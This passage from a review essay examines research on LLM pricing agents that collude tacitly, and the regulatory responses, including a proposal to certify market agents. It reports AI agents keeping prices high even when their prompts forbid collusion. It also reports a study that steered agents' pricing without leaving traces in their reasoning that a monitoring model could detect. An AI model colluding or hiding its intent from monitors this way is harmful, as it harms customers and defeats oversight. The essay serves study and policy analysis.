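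The older experiments, though numerous, also cover a fairly narrow range of markets. According to Lee, almost all of them give every firm the same algorithm, and most have only two firms. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) similarly criticizes LLM studies as often limited to two agents and a fixed way of interacting. This criticism is fair to the market-division experiments the paper cites but less fair to the literature as a whole, which now includes pricing markets with four or five sellers, auctions with ten agents and markets that mix models from different companies.

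The older literature is clearly ahead in theory and in the number of conditions and runs its authors can afford to test.

### Capable models arrived late

Early language models were poor at setting prices. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the only model to pass the one-firm test of Fish and colleagues. Han and colleagues published their experiment that same year, so researchers started soon after a suitable model existed.

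Cheaper models took longer to become usable. When Garra looked for a substitute for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 failed the one-firm test, but its successor, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports tacit collusion among small open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models did not need the note files GPT-4 had relied on. A team without a large budget or access to a company's best model can now run a pricing experiment, which was difficult in 2023.

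Late arrival explains why the subject hardly existed before 2023, but not why studies in 2026 still have eight markets or five sessions.

Researchers also document two practical obstacles: closed models and the lack of data from real deployments. *EconEvals* omits Gemini 1.5 Pro from one test because the model was already deprecated by the time of data collection. Neither obstacle prevents a careful first laboratory study. Researchers can avoid the first by using an open model, but they would still lack data from real deployments.

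### An agent without an update rule

A Q-learner updates its estimates by a known formula, so Asker and colleagues could change one part of it, see prices fall and identify that part as a cause of the high prices.

For some other learning algorithms, mathematicians can predict where prices will end up. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof for winner-takes-all markets in which firms choose from a list of prices. If both firms use an algorithm with no "swap regret", meaning that in the long run neither could have gained by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, their average profit falls to at most the margin of a single step on the price list.

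No such result exists for an LLM agent, whose objective is stated in a paragraph of English. Bichler and colleagues instead wrote a simple program that imitates their summary agents. The program keeps most of its previous probabilities and shifts some weight towards prices that have recently been profitable. It avoids prices well above the ones it is using and tries only a few slightly higher ones. These rules reproduce both the low prices that summary agents reach against each other and their tendency to undercut slower algorithms. Researchers can analyse this program, but it imitates only one way of setting up an LLM agent, and they would need another program for agents that keep prices high.

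The lack of an update rule in LLM agents is documented, but its effect on the amount of research is partly conjecture. Calvano and colleagues' reasons for avoiding deep learning do suggest that economists prefer agents they can describe with a few numbers. An LLM agent also involves many design choices, including the model, its version, the prompt's wording, the memory, the data the agent receives and the form of its answer. Bichler and colleagues write that testing every combination is infeasible.

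In their own paper, they ran conventional algorithms for 2.8 billion periods in total but ran several of their mixed LLM markets only once.

Economists still dispute whether the high prices produced by Q-learning are genuine collusion. The dispute has become more productive because the algorithm's formula is known, so each side can alter the algorithm and show the other what happens.

### What the experiments cost

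Agrawal and colleagues say that limited resources kept them from running longer auctions or testing more than two models. Teams report very different budgets.

| Study | Work done | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Pricing game with GPT-4, five runs per setting | About $3,000 |
| Keppo and colleagues | All experiments with open models | Over 2,000 compute hours |
| Garra | 42-market replication and tests of three remedies | About $100 |
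| Tran and Yu | All work with GPT-5.2 | $109 |
| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | 220 markets with four sellers | About $107 (estimate) |

The last figure comes from list prices. Lee made 44,000 calls to each of four models, and the replies averaged between 73 and 112 tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. At the prices Lee gives, the replies cost about $36. If each prompt was about 1,000 tokens long, which is plausible for 20 rounds of history, the prompts cost another $70.

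The 2,000 compute hours equal 83 days on a single machine. That is a serious obstacle for a small team, but it arises because the researchers chose to run a reasoning model on their own hardware.

Many research groups could afford an experiment with 84 two-firm markets, enough to cover several wordings and currency units. At 300 periods per market, it would need roughly 50,000 calls, which would cost about $30 at Lee's rate of about 0.06 cents per call. With GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, the spending reported by Tran and Yu implies a cost closer to $1,700.

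Cost better explains the lack of very large studies. Calvano and colleagues ran a total of ten million sessions. Running the same number of two-firm LLM markets, at 300 periods each, would take six billion calls and cost about $3.6 million even with the cheapest models. LLM researchers therefore have to choose a few conditions in advance, and may choose badly, whereas Q-learning researchers can test a whole range.

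Cost was a good reason to run only a few markets in 2023 and 2024. By late 2026 it is a weak reason for most pricing experiments, though it still limits experiments that use long games or the most expensive models.

### Three groups of researchers

Economists, language-model researchers and AI safety researchers all study this subject but define collusion differently. The idea that this division explains the scattered evidence is mostly conjecture, and some facts count against it. Gonczarowski, who wrote the original pricing study with two coauthors, belongs to both an economics and a computer science department. Cahyono, who works in AI safety, builds on economists' studies of Q-learning as well as on LLM research.

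Researchers sometimes miss each other's work even within the same field. In a literature review, Lee calls the paper by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues the closest earlier work on mixed markets, but does not mention the study of mixed agents in the same logit market that Keppo and colleagues had released a year before. Both papers draw on the same economic literature, so the speed at which new work appears may explain the omission better than a divide between disciplines does.

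Researchers also repeat results without much checking. In Lin and colleagues' typical GPT-4o run, customers paid less than they would have under Nash competition, but *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* cites the study as demonstrating tacit collusion, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* does much the same. Better evidence of harm appeared only in a later version of the study.

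Another explanation is that safety researchers have concentrated on single systems, although they identified the wider problem early. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems by Anwar and colleagues, warned that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues named collusion as one of three basic ways groups of agents can fail, along with miscoordination and conflict.

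Most of the experiments on collusion by safety researchers came in 2025 and 2026, after the problem was already on the research agenda. Running experiments on a problem is much harder than putting it on the agenda, which could explain the delay. A simpler explanation also fits: few people were deploying groups of agents before then.

### Regulators and funders take an interest

Most official statements so far concern pricing software in general. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department intervened in a price-fixing case in March 2024 to argue that "hotel companies cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws". California has since passed a law to protect plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy, but neither the law nor the intervention was a response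 to LLM agents.

Some officials have begun to address autonomous systems. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official's 2025 warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Daniel Glad said that "The model did it" is not compliance, and that a company should understand how its pricing technology works. The European Commission's competition department has also hosted a presentation of Fish and colleagues' research in its seminar series on cartels, but none of these steps created new rules.

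Jain and Kiran, two software engineers, argue that the debate has focused on data and optimisation and overlooked the language of prompts. In their test, two agents built on Google's Gemini chose how much of two products to make. The agents split the products between them within two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but had only partly specialised by the fifth round when it was about dominating the competition.

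Based on this, the paper recommends that firms disclose their prompts and test different wordings before deployment, and that regulators update their guidance. Testing several wordings is sensible, and much larger experiments support it. But the paper's own test lasted only ten rounds per prompt, and the paper reports no competitive benchmark, so the test cannot show that customers were harmed.

Funding has also broadened. Fish and colleagues received support from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US National Science Foundation. The companies' help makes experiments cheaper, but it also makes researchers partly dependent on the firms whose products they test. The Pathfinder Fellowship, run by an organisation called Kairos, supported Cahyono's work, and the Australian government paid for a framework on multi-agent risks. This range of funders shows wider interest in the subject, but without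 the amounts it does not show how large the field has become.

### A proposal to certify market agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* contains the most ambitious policy proposal, which would require firms to get a certificate before letting a reasoning agent make decisions that affect a market.

The argument starts from the evidence that courts need. In experiments with DeepSeek-R1 in the logit market, agents tended towards tacit collusion even when their prompts told them not to collude. A firm could therefore show a court a blameless prompt while its agent kept prices high. The researchers also found ways to steer the agents towards very collusive or very competitive pricing without leaving signs in the written reasoning that another language model could detect. If neither the prompt nor the reasoning reveals an intention to collude, a legal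 test based on intention will fail. The remaining option is to observe the agent in situations like those it will face, and to make the firm prove that the agent competes.

Critics might reply that human managers may lawfully follow each other's prices, so software should be allowed to as well. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is hard for people to sustain and for courts to prove, not because it is harmless. If software makes tacit collusion easy, that reason no longer applies. This is a good answer, but it depends on evidence that LLM agents make sustained collusion easy.

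That evidence is more mixed than the proposal implies. Lee's DeepSeek sellers captured only about a quarter of the available monopoly gain, and Tran and Yu found that eight of nine untrained models did not punish price cuts. The effects of instructions also vary. In Garra's experiments, a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not all of them fell to the competitive level, while GPT-5-mini agents told to avoid collusion sometimes priced almost at cost.

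The paper also responds to the objection that laboratory markets are unrealistic, arguing that real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand, which should make collusion easier than in the laboratory. This argument leaves out factors that make collusion harder, such as new competitors and changing costs.

A certificate would also have to cover much more than the model, since Bichler and colleagues found that prices depend on how a firm sets up its agent. If a firm changed the agent's prompt, data feed or memory after it passed the test, the agent could behave quite differently. Regulators would need to decide which changes require a new test and which rivals the agent should face in it. Garra tested a remedy that avoids some of these problems by charging agents expected damages for high prices. This brought prices under the profit prompt close to the Nash level, but a regulator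 using it would need to know the competitive price.

### Who could act on collusion between firms?

The Australian-funded framework *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) distinguishes three settings by who controls the agents. In the first, a single organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

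A remedy for collusion that works in one of these settings may be unavailable in another. A company whose two agents approve each other's faulty work can wipe their memories or rewrite the rule that caused the problem. Two rival sellers on a marketplace cannot inspect each other's agents, but the marketplace's operator can record every price and set conditions for taking part. Sellers who trade through their own websites have no such operator, so competition authorities have to act with much less information.

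Reid and colleagues wrote the framework for organisations, policymakers and researchers, and it does not recommend particular laws. One gap they identify is the need for better ways to evaluate groups of agents, on which other controls depend. No single company can fill this gap for collusion between firms, because it can test its own agent but rarely has access to the agents its competitors will use.
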